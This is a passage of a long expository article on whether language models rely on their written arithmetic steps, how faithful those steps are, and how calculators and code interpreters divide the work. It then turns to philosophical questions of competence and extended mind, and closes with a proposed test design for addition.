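No one seems to have run quite that test on a general-purpose model that chooses its own steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, comes closest. The study uses Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published versions of the model, called checkpoints, from successive stages of its training:

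- The *imitation checkpoint* had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning).
- The *preference checkpoint* had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.
- The *final checkpoint* had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that a program could verify.

Dalton gave all three checkpoints addition problems with two-, four- and six-digit numbers, asking for either the answer alone or step-by-step reasoning first. Asking for steps raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% and the imitation checkpoint's from 79.1% to 84.1%, while the preference checkpoint's fell slightly, from 83.3% to 80.8%. Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant, and it wasn't significantly larger than the imitation checkpoint's.

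These figures include only sums for which the model finished both answers. The final checkpoint often failed to finish both, sometimes because it got stuck in its reasoning, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit sums were compared. Its results would be much worse if unfinished answers counted as wrong.

#### Carries inside the network

Dalton trained probes to recover carries from the imitation and final checkpoints. At the end of the prompt, the probes identified the carry into a column about 71% of the time for the imitation checkpoint and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written steps, they did little better than this baseline, at 57% and 61%. So some information about carries is present, but these probes recover it only weakly, and later training hardly changed that.

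If the network uses this information, changing it should change the answer. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which swapping the carry into one column should alter that column's digit and nothing else, and tried three methods:

1. Push the internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite carry. This had no measurable effect.
2. Train a search method to find a part of the activity that would swap the carry when exchanged between two sums. It selected about half of the activity in one layer, yet produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 tests for the imitation checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one.
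3. Copy the activity of the eight tokens just before the column's calculation from a sum with the opposite carry. This never produced the predicted answer in 64 tests.

The network may still have an internal carry despite these failures. The carry may be spread over more layers or positions than Dalton changed. The model may also have reread the carry from the text, which none of the three methods altered. Kudo and colleagues had more success when they replaced the activity of whole equations across four layers, though on much simpler calculations.

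#### Exchanging the written steps

The text had a much clearer effect. Dalton took 77 four- and six-digit sums for which all three checkpoints had written complete solutions, and gave each checkpoint its own steps and those of the other two. Each checkpoint got the most answers right when using the final checkpoint's steps. Given the same steps, the three did about equally well. Training after the imitation stage had evidently improved the model's steps more than its ability to use them.

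A similar experiment with 100 two- and four-digit sums suggests a reason. The final checkpoint's solutions ended in the right answer for 97 sums and the imitation checkpoint's for 90. With the final checkpoint's steps, the two models scored 95% and 96%. With the imitation checkpoint's steps, they scored 91% and 89%. So a model given another model's steps mostly gave the answer that those steps led to.

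The models would have answered more of these sums correctly without the written steps. Given no steps, the imitation checkpoint got 99% right and the final checkpoint got 98%. Both checkpoints could answer ten of the sums correctly without steps, but the imitation checkpoint had written wrong solutions to them. Given those solutions, the imitation checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint repeated it seven times.

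This shows that the text can override an answer the model would otherwise have got right. But the kind of copying Liu found would produce the same result. Dalton acknowledges that the models may have calculated from the steps, checked an answer against them, or simply extracted a number.

Dalton also interrupted the steps at different points and asked for an answer. The models often answered correctly before the first step, then did much worse, and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later point. The answer therefore becomes stable late, as in the experiments of Kudo and colleagues. The interruption itself may partly cause the dip in the middle, since a model that has just worked out the tens column is likely to give that result when asked for the answer.

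#### Hiding the carries

Another experiment is harder to explain by copying. Dalton blocked the model's attention to selected statements so it could not read them when it wrote the rest of the solution. All three checkpoints continued from the same partial solutions, which the final checkpoint had written for 51 four-digit sums.

Hiding a statement that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did no more harm than hiding a random one, but the carry usually appears in the statement before it as well. Dalton therefore hid both. The final checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when a random pair of statements was hidden. The imitation checkpoint's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% for a random pair.

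Dalton mainly measured how often the digit in the affected column changed. By this measure, the carry statements clearly mattered more than random pairs for the final checkpoint, but the result for the imitation checkpoint was uncertain. Other digits also changed, and some solutions never finished. The models evidently needed these statements to continue properly, but this is a weaker finding than the one for 8493 × 7, where a different carry led to a specific different answer.

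Experimenters can easily underestimate how much the answer depends on a written value if that value appears in more than one place. Removing only the second mention of each carry, for example, would have made it seem that the model didn't need carries.

Depending more on written steps doesn't always make a model more accurate. In a related test that kept the text fixed, hiding carry statements changed the predictions of the preference and final checkpoints more than those of the imitation checkpoint. Yet the preference checkpoint was the one that did slightly worse when it wrote steps. When a model relies on its written steps, mistakes in those steps also affect its answers. In subtraction, the checkpoints differed less in their reliance on borrow statements, so the pattern may not fully apply to other operations.

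### How a model can learn to ignore its steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small networks trained from scratch. Each training example had a problem, one written step and an answer, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

All calculations were modulo 97, so 18 − 19 equals 96. A network can get 96 by subtracting 19 from the 18 in the written step, or by doing both operations from the original problem. If the training data contain no errors, the two methods produce identical text. To distinguish them, the researchers replaced the 18 with another number after training and checked whether the answer changed to match.

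Networks trained on error-free data used the written step. The researchers then replaced the 18 in that step with a random number in some of the training examples but kept the right answer, which made the step a less reliable guide. The networks still used the step when a small share of the examples contained such errors. Once that share passed a certain threshold, they increasingly ignored the step and calculated the answer from the problem.

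Wang and colleagues attribute this tolerance to a preference for simple rules, since one operation is easier to learn than two. To test this, they made the problems harder, so that skipping the step would require three operations. The networks then kept using the step at higher error rates, as the explanation predicts.

A network can also change its method during training. When 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained errors, the network first relied on the step. Later, when the step and the problem disagreed, it spread its guesses almost evenly over all possible answers. Eventually it ignored the step. When the error rates were swapped, it kept using the step. Wang and colleagues interpret the phase of near-even guessing as an early form of self-checking, because the network had learned to detect a contradiction.

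They also argue that shortcuts make networks more likely to skip steps, much as Qwen did when it multiplied by 1. Their test included problems that ended with a multiplication by 0. The answer to those is 0 whatever the written step contains, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the network ignored the step. Zhu and colleagues' multiplication by 1 is better evidence, since changing a carry there should have changed the result.

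The networks had only three layers, and each problem had only one written step. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training reasoning models. It offers a plausible explanation of how unfaithful steps could arise. Training text contains worked solutions with mistakes in the middle and the right answer at the end, which could train a model to ignore the middle steps when it can reach the answer without them. This has not been tested in large language models.

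### How far the dependence goes

The evidence that the answer depends on the written steps is strongest for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Changing a single written carry in a multiplication usually changed its answer to exactly the one the new carry implied. There is also good evidence for models of up to 34 billion parameters on short chains of single-digit calculations, at least when the prompt demonstrates the format. When Olmo-3 chose its own steps for ordinary addition, it needed its statements about carries, but nobody has shown that changing one carry changes its answer as column addition predicts.

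None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026, but there is indirect evidence that such models use what they write, at least on long calculations. In the experiments with long lists of numbers described earlier, models that wrote out their reasoning, including GPT-5, handled far longer lists than models that didn't. Extra forward passes could account for some of this difference, but filler tokens, which also add forward passes, have produced far smaller gains. GPT-5 was therefore probably using results it had written down, though the experiments don't show which ones or how.

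The argument doesn't apply to 4787 + 5216, which most current models can add directly. If a model writes five correct lines for this sum, the lines alone don't show whether it used them. It may have ignored them, or it may have followed them so closely that one wrong carry would have led it to a wrong answer, even though it could add the numbers without them.

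## What a calculator or code call does, and what it leaves to the model

When a model sends 4787 + 5216 to a calculator, the calculator adds the numbers with a fixed program that handles every carry the same way, whether or not the model saw similar sums in training. The remaining uncertainty is about the steps before and after the addition, nearly all of which the model performs.

### One call from start to finish

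Suppose a user writes that a museum had 4787 visitors in May and 5216 in June, and asks for the total.

| Step | Who performs it | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool would help | Model | Decides to call | Answers directly and misses a carry |
| Turn the question into an expression | Model | May + June | Subtracts instead |
| Copy the operands | Model | 4787 and 5216 | Writes 4778 |
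| Format the call | Model | `calculator(4787 + 5216)` | Leaves out a bracket |
| Detect the call and run it | Outside software | 10003 | Overflow or timeout |
| Put the result into the text | Outside software | 10003 | Cuts off a long result |
| Use the result | Model | "10,003 visitors" | Ignores or miscopies it |

Copying is the easiest of these steps to overlook. If the model swaps two digits and writes 4778, the calculator returns 9994. It gives no error message because it has correctly added the numbers it received, and 9994 looks about as plausible as 10003. The model could still catch the mistake, because 7 + 6 ends in 3 and the total should too. The mistake would also be visible in a log of the call.

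A call involves much less copying than a long scratchpad. To add two 100-digit numbers, the model copies 200 digits into the call and about 100 back out. If it miscopied one digit in 10,000, it would copy all of them correctly about 97% of the time. The shrinking scratchpad described earlier needs 9,900 copies, so at the same error rate the model would copy every digit correctly only 37% of the time.

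External software detects a call by looking for a fixed pattern in the model's output, such as a pair of calculator tags (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*). The calculator returns nothing until the pattern is complete, so the model gets no feedback while writing the expression.

Writing the right expression can be hard. One of their test questions begins "What is subtraction of 69 divided by 6 plus 7049", adds three more numbers in the same way, and ends with "from 9936". The model has to see that everything before "from" belongs in brackets:

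9936 − (69 ÷ 6 + 7049 + 13 + 50 + 643) = 2169.5

Without the brackets, the calculator would return 17679.5, again with no error message. Yue and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a calculator on questions like this. Words replaced numbers or operations in 70% of the test questions, but in only 10% of the training questions. The models got 56 to 80% of the answers right, depending on the model and training method. The calculator could handle all of these sums, so the remaining errors must come mostly from the model's part of the work.

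In another task, the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, such as 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4 to make −4212. (One solution is 2900 − 5911 − 1205 + 4.) After one kind of training, the smaller model entered numbers about 0.7 times per attempt that weren't in the question. Sometimes it had done part of the calculation without the calculator and entered a wrong result. A different training method eliminated these invented numbers, but the model still solved only 49% of the problems, because it mostly tried combinations without using the results to choose the next one.

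A *code interpreter* runs whole programs, and a model often calls it several times. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes these calls as a loop. The model reads a problem *x* and writes reasoning *y*₀ and a program *c*₀. The interpreter returns an output *o*₀, and the model then writes *y*₁ and *c*₁ with *x*, *y*₀, *c*₀ and *o*₀ in its context. Every round repeats the steps in the table, so a wrong number can spread from one program to the next. The model can also correct itself along the way, and the researchers found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts.

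### From marked sums to code interpreters

The word problems in GSM8K, published in 2021, come with solutions that mark each calculation. A model trained on them learns to write the same marks, and a calculator can then fill in the results. The model still plans the solution in prose, one small calculation at a time.

In 2023, two groups moved more of the work into code with similar methods, program-aided language models and program of thoughts. In both, the model writes its solution as a program, which an interpreter runs. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues cite gains of up to 13.5% on school-level mathematics from this approach. Toolformer, also from 2023, trained a model to decide when to call a tool and what to send it. More recent methods often let the model use a real interpreter during reinforcement learning.

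### Requesting, writing and simulating

When a model requests an addition by writing `4787 + 5216` in a call, it shows that it can identify the operation the question needs, but not that it can carry, since a model that couldn't add two digits could write the same call.

A model can also *write* a program for column addition, even though Python has addition built in:

```
def add(a, b):                    # a and b are strings of digits
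    n = max(len(a), len(b))
    a, b = a.zfill(n), b.zfill(n)
    carry, answer = 0, ""
    for i in range(n - 1, -1, -1):
        total = int(a[i]) + int(b[i]) + carry
        answer = str(total % 10) + answer
        carry = total // 10
    return ("1" if carry else "") + answer
```

These are the five instructions of the schoolbook method in another language. The program works for numbers of any length, so the model has produced a general procedure. We can test it on thousands of sums without running the model again. The program is better evidence of understanding than a request, but it mainly shows that the model can describe the method. Programs like this are common in training text, so the model may be reciting one.

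Finally, the model can *simulate* the program by writing out the value of each variable at every step, as in the rule-following training of Hu and colleagues. The program then serves as instructions for a scratchpad, and because the model carries them out itself, it can make the same mistakes as with any other scratchpad.

### Running a program or following it

If a model does better with code than with prose, the cause could be the code or the computer that runs it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations separately. The models solved each problem in prose, then wrote a program and simulated it without running it. The researchers also ran the same program in Python.

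The main experiment used six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and route planning. The researchers also tested two stronger models on 350 problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Prose | Simulated program | Program run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all tasks | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| Six models, arithmetic | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
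| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

For the six models, writing a program first made almost no difference unless Python ran it. When the program gave the right answer in Python, the model's simulation of it was wrong about two thirds of the time. So these models could often write a correct method that they couldn't reliably carry out.

The reverse happened in only 1.6% of all cases, where the model answered correctly although running its program failed. Even then, it may have ignored the program and solved the problem directly. Tong and colleagues express the advantage of running code as the share of cases in which only the Python run succeeded minus the share in which only the simulation did. Here that is 33.1 − 1.6, or about 31.5 percentage points.

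The overall scores are probably too low. All three methods scored zero on the tasks that include ordinary sorting, which these models can surely program, so the required answer format may have been the problem. This would affect the comparison between the methods less, since it would have lowered all three scores.

The advantage of running code was smaller for GPT-5.4, at about 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have simulated programs far better than it reasoned in prose, but its scores cover 330 problems for prose, 158 for simulation and only 138 for running the code. If every missing answer counted as wrong, prose would score higher. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models can now follow their own programs reliably, though the results for the six weaker models are hard to explain except by poor execution.

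### Knowing when to call

The first step in the table also requires the model to judge its own abilities. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test with 18 kinds of task, some easy enough to solve directly and some nearly impossible without a tool. The calculator problems range from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions and trillions.

The six models in the study, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls, including on the hard tasks that needed them. Qwen3-4B lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that this eliminated.

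Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks. But the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

The researchers also looked for signs of this judgement inside the models. They had each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the answer was wrong. A probe then predicted the label from the model's internal activity just before it started to answer. In 89 to 96% of pairs with one task of each kind, the probe correctly identified the task that needed a tool.

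Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. "Know" may be too strong, since the probe could be detecting long numbers or unfamiliar names, which predict failure, rather than the model's judgement of its own abilities. But the probe also worked on related kinds of task that it hadn't been trained on. Its signal is useful either way. When the researchers used it to begin each response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy.

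For arithmetic, calling a tool too often does less harm than calling it too rarely. An unnecessary call for 20 + 20 wastes a little time and money, but skipping the call for a long sum can lead to a wrong answer.

### Choosing what to compute

A model can call a tool at the right time and still use it in the wrong way. In *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between using code as a calculator for individual computations within a solution and writing the whole solution as a program.

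One example asks for 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), where 1000! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1000. A program that computed the factorials and divided them failed because the result was too large for the number format. The calculation worked when 800! was cancelled by hand first and Python multiplied the remaining numbers. The failed program, as printed, also has 100! where the question has 2!, so it would have given the wrong answer even without the overflow.

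In another example, the task is to find the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π. When the model checked candidates one call at a time, it ran out of available text before finding an answer, while a single program with a loop found 5926535897. This number starts at the fourth decimal, so even one call per candidate should have found it quickly. But the tool tested only the numbers the model sent, and after the first ten digits the model moved on to "the next 10 digits", apparently skipping the overlapping candidates.

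The researchers trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on solutions of both kinds and then on preferences between them. On every test, the second stage increased the share of problems that the model solved with code. On AIME 2024, a contest for American high-school students, that share rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, though this is only an increase from two to eight problems out of 30.

The model also used code more often after the second stage, so these gains may not come from better choices. On MATH500, a set of harder school and contest problems, the share of its answers with code that were right fell from about 91% before that stage to 90% after it. This share also fell slightly on GSM8K. More frequent use of code therefore accounts for the whole gain on these two tests. On problems from the same collection as the training data, the share rose from 84% to 97%, which better supports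 the idea that the model had learned to choose.

### Correct results that the model ignores

Even if every earlier step goes well, the model can reject the result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give the example of a problem that asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The squared distance is

*x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)²,

which is smallest when *x*² = 16, where it equals 17. The model had reached 18 by its own reasoning. Its code returned 17, but the model answered 18 anyway.

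The researchers had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions to find out how common this is. Of the wrong solutions, 40 to 60% contained a conflict between the solving model's reasoning and a tool result, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Ignored correct tool results accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets. These figures depend on the reviewing model, which may have misread some solutions.

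This need not contradict Liu's finding that small models copy a number presented as the answer. A tool result in the middle of a solution isn't necessarily labelled as the final answer, and here the model had already worked out a different number.

Always trusting the tool would be a mistake too. A model that has typed 4778 instead of 4787 should reject 9994. The researchers therefore tried to estimate from the code whether its result was trustworthy. They took the probability of the most likely token at each position in the code and calculated the geometric mean:

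*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

If *C* was above a threshold, they inserted an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise, they told the model to reconsider its reasoning and code in light of the result. Without retraining, this raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points on five sets of mathematics problems. Some of the gain may come from the instruction to stop and answer, since the method also usually shortened solutions. The method would miss a copying error if the model was confident in its code, because *C* measures that confidence and doesn't compare the code with the question.

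### Whether tools enlarge what a model can solve

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) offers two proofs that tools let a model solve new problems, in addition to saving work on those it could already solve. The proofs start from an earlier theory that reinforcement learning on text alone can only make a model's existing solutions more or less likely, because training can't reward a solution the original model would never write.

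The first proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that assigns a random string of *m* bits to every input and always gives the same string for the same input. A model with access to the oracle can look up the string. Without access, it can only guess, and will be right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If both models are otherwise identical and a solution needs this string, then

probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ.

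For *m* = 128, the probability without the tool is practically zero. The proof is sound, but it concerns missing information, whereas the digits of 4787 + 5216 already determine the answer. A calculator adds only a reliable way to work it out. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file into a short code. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, so a model could in principle work through it in writing.

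The second proof is more relevant to arithmetic because it is about how much text a method needs. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out every check takes many millions. For any limit on text length, we can choose a problem so large that the program fits but the written steps don't.

This proof compares the methods used to reach an answer. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one is impractical in writing, but a model that knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Lin and Xu treat these as different methods, so making a new method possible doesn't always make a new problem solvable.

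The argument is also weaker for a single long addition. Lin and Xu count the question, the call and the result towards the limit, and all three grow with the number of digits. A scratchpad with one line per column grows at the same rate but uses more tokens per digit. The difference is much larger for multiplication. Working out the product of two 100-digit numbers in writing means multiplying 10,000 pairs of digits, but a call needs only the 200 digits of the question and a result of about the same length.

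In both proofs, the model with the tool can always do at least as well, because it could choose not to use it. But this doesn't guarantee that a real model will choose well, so the experiments matter. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and tested it on 512 difficult contest problems, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right:

| Attempts per problem | Text only | With Python |
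|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The gap between the model with Python and the text model stayed at about 14 percentage points even with 256 attempts per problem. It should have shrunk with more attempts if Python only helped the model find answers it could already reach. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text model.

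The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning and the text model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B. Training alone may not explain the gap, since Lin and Xu point to earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text didn't improve results over many attempts. Including a trained text model in the same table would have settled whether it does.

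Python also helped by about 9 points on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to computation. In some solutions, the model used short programs to test a guess before trying to prove it, so the tool was helping it search for a method as well as do the arithmetic. But when the researchers trained the model to call Python earlier, the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, with no clear change in accuracy.

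### How general the tool is

Python stores whole numbers with as many digits as memory allows and adds them all by the same general procedure. The model has to send the right numbers, but a chain of a thousand nines is no harder for Python than any other sum of the same length.

Many calculators, and Python when it divides with `/`, use *floating-point* numbers, a less general format that usually keeps about 16 significant digits. In this format, 9007199254740992 + 1 gives 9007199254740992, because the format can't represent the next whole number exactly. The factorial example overflowed because the exact answer has 591 digits, and a floating-point number can't go much above 10³⁰⁸. Python's whole-number division, written `//`, would have avoided the overflow.

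Rounding can also leave a tiny number where the exact result is zero. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model asked Python for the solutions of

*z*³ + 2*z*² + 2*z* + 4 = 0.

Two of them are √2 times *i* and −√2 times *i*, where *i* is the square root of −1, so their real part is exactly 0. Python returned a real part of about 0.00000000000000017. The model correctly treated this as zero, without any indication in the output that it should.

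A correct program can also take too long. Of the failed runs that Tong and colleagues analysed, 9% hit the time limit (32% for Claude Haiku 4.5), and about 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer.

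## Whose ability it is, and how to measure it

A model that sends two 50-digit numbers to Python can give the right total without computing any carries itself. With a scratchpad, it has to work through all 50 columns and may skip or repeat one. With neither, it may get even the first digit wrong. The same model therefore has at least three scores on the same sums, and people who disagree about whether it "can add" often have different scores in mind.

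### Slips and missing knowledge

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the right form, and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited. These are failures of performance, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends making the same distinction for machines.

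Psychologists tell the two apart by removing the suspected constraint. Babies who drop their favourite toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at unsupported objects that floated, so they evidently expected things to fall. In another of Firestone's examples, researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, because chimpanzees can't produce English sounds. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't the main obstacle.

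Suppose a model adds two 50-digit numbers with a scratchpad and writes a wrong carry in column 31. The error is probably a slip if the model gets that column right when asked about it alone and usually gets it right when it repeats the whole sum. If it makes the same mistake in every sum where a column contains 8 + 1 and an incoming carry, it hasn't learned that case of addition.

A model that loses its place is harder to classify. If it often uses the same digit twice after column 30, we could blame its memory, as we do with nested sentences. But moving one column to the left is part of the schoolbook method, so a model that can't do this reliably in long numbers has only some of the procedure. We can find out which part is missing by labelling the digits so they are easy to find. If the errors disappear, the model can add and carry but can't keep its place, which is more useful to know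 than whether the original error counts as performance or competence.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because a defender can blame any failure on some constraint. To prevent this, the tester should name the constraint beforehand and predict what will happen without it.

A model's failure can also have more than one cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for why models that seem to track what other people believe don't act on it. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. For addition problems, a prompt that asks for column-by-column working can bring out a method that the model has but doesn't normally use. To find out whether the model represents a carry but doesn't use it, researchers have to change its internal activity, as Dalton tried to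 do.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Most people can't add 50-digit numbers in their heads, and they make mistakes on paper too. Firestone suggests putting machine-like constraints on people as well as human-like constraints on machines. A fair human comparison for a model's direct answer would be someone who has to say the total aloud from the first digit onwards, without writing anything down.

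### Whether the ability includes the scratchpad

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's thinking can include things outside the head. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed that the museum was at that address before he looked. Applied to addition, the argument has four steps:

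1. If a process would count as part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, it also counts when it happens outside.
2. When people add in their heads, remembering the carry is part of the adding.
3. A carry on paper does the same job, since the person stores it in one step and uses it in the next.
4. The written carry is therefore part of the adding, and the ability to add long numbers belongs to the person together with the paper.

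For a language model, the forward pass replaces the head and the scratchpad replaces the paper. We can then test the third step by changing a carry in the scratchpad and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. It usually did for the small Qwen model that multiplied 8493 by 7, so the third step held in most cases. The step fails for a model that writes a correct carry and then ignores it.

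Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily use it and trusts what it contains. A scratchpad meets these conditions fairly well, because the model can read it on every pass and tends to accept its contents. A calculator meets them less well, because it is available only if someone has connected it, and models sometimes reject its correct results.

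Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the first step, arguing that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They mock the inference by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician.

Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't see anything either, but it is part of a system that does. On his view, the connection matters because it makes the pencil and paper part of a larger process, and the whole process does the adding.

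Adams and Aizawa propose that a process counts as thinking only if it uses representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The digits on a page or in a scratchpad fail this test because they stand for numbers only by agreement. But philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model passes, so we can't use this criterion to separate the model from its scratchpad until we have decided whether the model thinks at all.

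Fortunately, we don't need to settle this to measure arithmetic. We can ask which part of the work each component does:

| | Keeps the carries | Adds each column | Chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with paper | Paper | Person | Person |
| Person with calculator | Calculator | Calculator | Person until the keys are pressed, then calculator |
| Model with scratchpad | Text | Model | Model |
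| Model with calculator | Calculator | Calculator | Model until the call, then calculator |

Without the paper, the person can still add any single column, while someone who loses the calculator may not be able to do even that. Clark and Chalmers' first step doesn't capture this difference, because a calculator chip implanted in the brain would arguably count as part of the person's thinking too. But many arithmetic exams allow paper and ban calculators, because they test whether the pupil can carry out the procedure, which paper leaves to the pupil.

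For addition, a scratchpad differs in kind from a calculator because the model produces each line with its own forward passes, and the text only stores the result. Using text this way is also normal for a language model, which has to read back what it has written even when it gives a direct answer of several tokens.

A code interpreter falls between the two. If the model writes the program for column addition shown earlier, it supplies the procedure and the computer executes it. Hu and colleagues reversed this by giving models a program to follow. Supplying a procedure and executing it are separate abilities, and a model that adds with only a scratchpad needs both.

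### Four test conditions

A tester can separate these contributions by giving the model the same sums under four conditions:

| Condition | What a high score shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| No written steps | The network can add these numbers within its forward passes | Whether it would succeed on longer numbers |
| Written steps | The model and its text can produce the answer | Whether the answer depends on the steps |
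| Supplied steps | The model can follow a method or continue correct working | Whether it would have found the method itself |
| Tools | The model can set up the sum and report the result | Whether it can carry |

Low scores are ambiguous too. A model that fails without written steps may have learned the schoolbook method but have nowhere to write the carries. If it fails with written steps, it may have run out of space, and if it fails with a tool, it may have formatted the call badly.

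"Supplied steps" can mean either the rules or partly completed working, and testers should try both. Giving the model the rules tests whether it can execute them. Giving it correct working up to column 30 tests whether it can continue when it has made no earlier mistakes of its own. If the working includes the last column, the model may only have to copy the total.

The differences between scores are often more informative than the scores themselves. If a model gets 40% of the sums right without steps and 95% with them, writing the steps helped. Replacing the steps with filler tokens would show how much of the gain came from the extra forward passes. If supplying the rules raises a low score to 95%, the model could execute the method but hadn't been using it.

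Testing a model with tools takes more than one condition, because the model's choice to call them also affects the score. Sun and colleagues gave their models the same tasks under five instructions, which required tools, made them optional, asked for calls only when necessary, described tools as expensive, or banned them. The difference in scores between requiring and banning tools measures what the tools add. If a model does worse when tools are optional than when they are required, it is probably misjudging when it needs help.

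Their benchmark also separates three reasons for needing a tool: the calculation is too large, the model lacks a fact, or the task takes too many sequential steps. Some of the hard factual tasks concern invented people and events, so the facts are available only through the tool. A large gain on those tasks isn't evidence about arithmetic, so an average over all the tasks would be hard to interpret.

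### A worked test of addition

A model could score 98% on random four-digit sums by using a general procedure, a short lookahead or a good collection of heuristics. A test can distinguish these methods only if it varies the features of a sum that affect them differently.

*Length.* The test could use 400 random sums at each of several lengths, such as 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 digits. If the chance of an error per column stays the same, doubling the length squares the success rate. A model that gets 90% right at 50 digits should then get about 81% at 100 digits and 66% at 200. With 400 sums, the typical sampling error at 81% is about two points, so a score of 60% at 100 digits would be clear evidence that the model makes more errors per column as the numbers grow. The tester must also check that the answer fits within the model's token limit, since a scratchpad for 200 columns takes about 4,000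 tokens at 20 tokens per line.

A test of carry chains should use sums of the same length that contain runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 columns, each adding up to 9. The column to the right of the run should start a carry in exactly half of the sums. The runs should be placed at random in otherwise random numbers, since a sum made entirely of such columns gives an answer like 10003 or 9999, and the model might recognise the pattern. Someone following the schoolbook method finds these columns no harder than others. A model that looks only one column ahead has to guess even when the run is a single column long, and it has to guess more often when the run is longer.

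Testing a model on missing digit combinations requires control over the training data, so it suits models that researchers train or fine-tune themselves. They could remove every sum with 7 + 8 in the hundreds column but keep 7 + 8 in the other columns. A model that uses the same addition table for every column should do as well on the missing sums as on others. This is a cleaner test than removing a whole block of sums, which takes away several kinds of similarity at once. The block method does give consistent results, though, since GPT-2's failures moved with the missing block when Hu and colleagues moved and resized it.

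*An unfamiliar number base.* Nobody can remove 7 + 8 from the training of a finished commercial model, but a tester can change the rules. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9. The running example then becomes:

```
7 + 6 + 0 = thirteen, write 4, carry 1
8 + 1 + 1 = ten,      write 1, carry 1
7 + 2 + 1 = ten,      write 1, carry 1
4 + 5 + 1 = ten,      write 1, carry 1
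no columns left, write 1
answer: 11114
```

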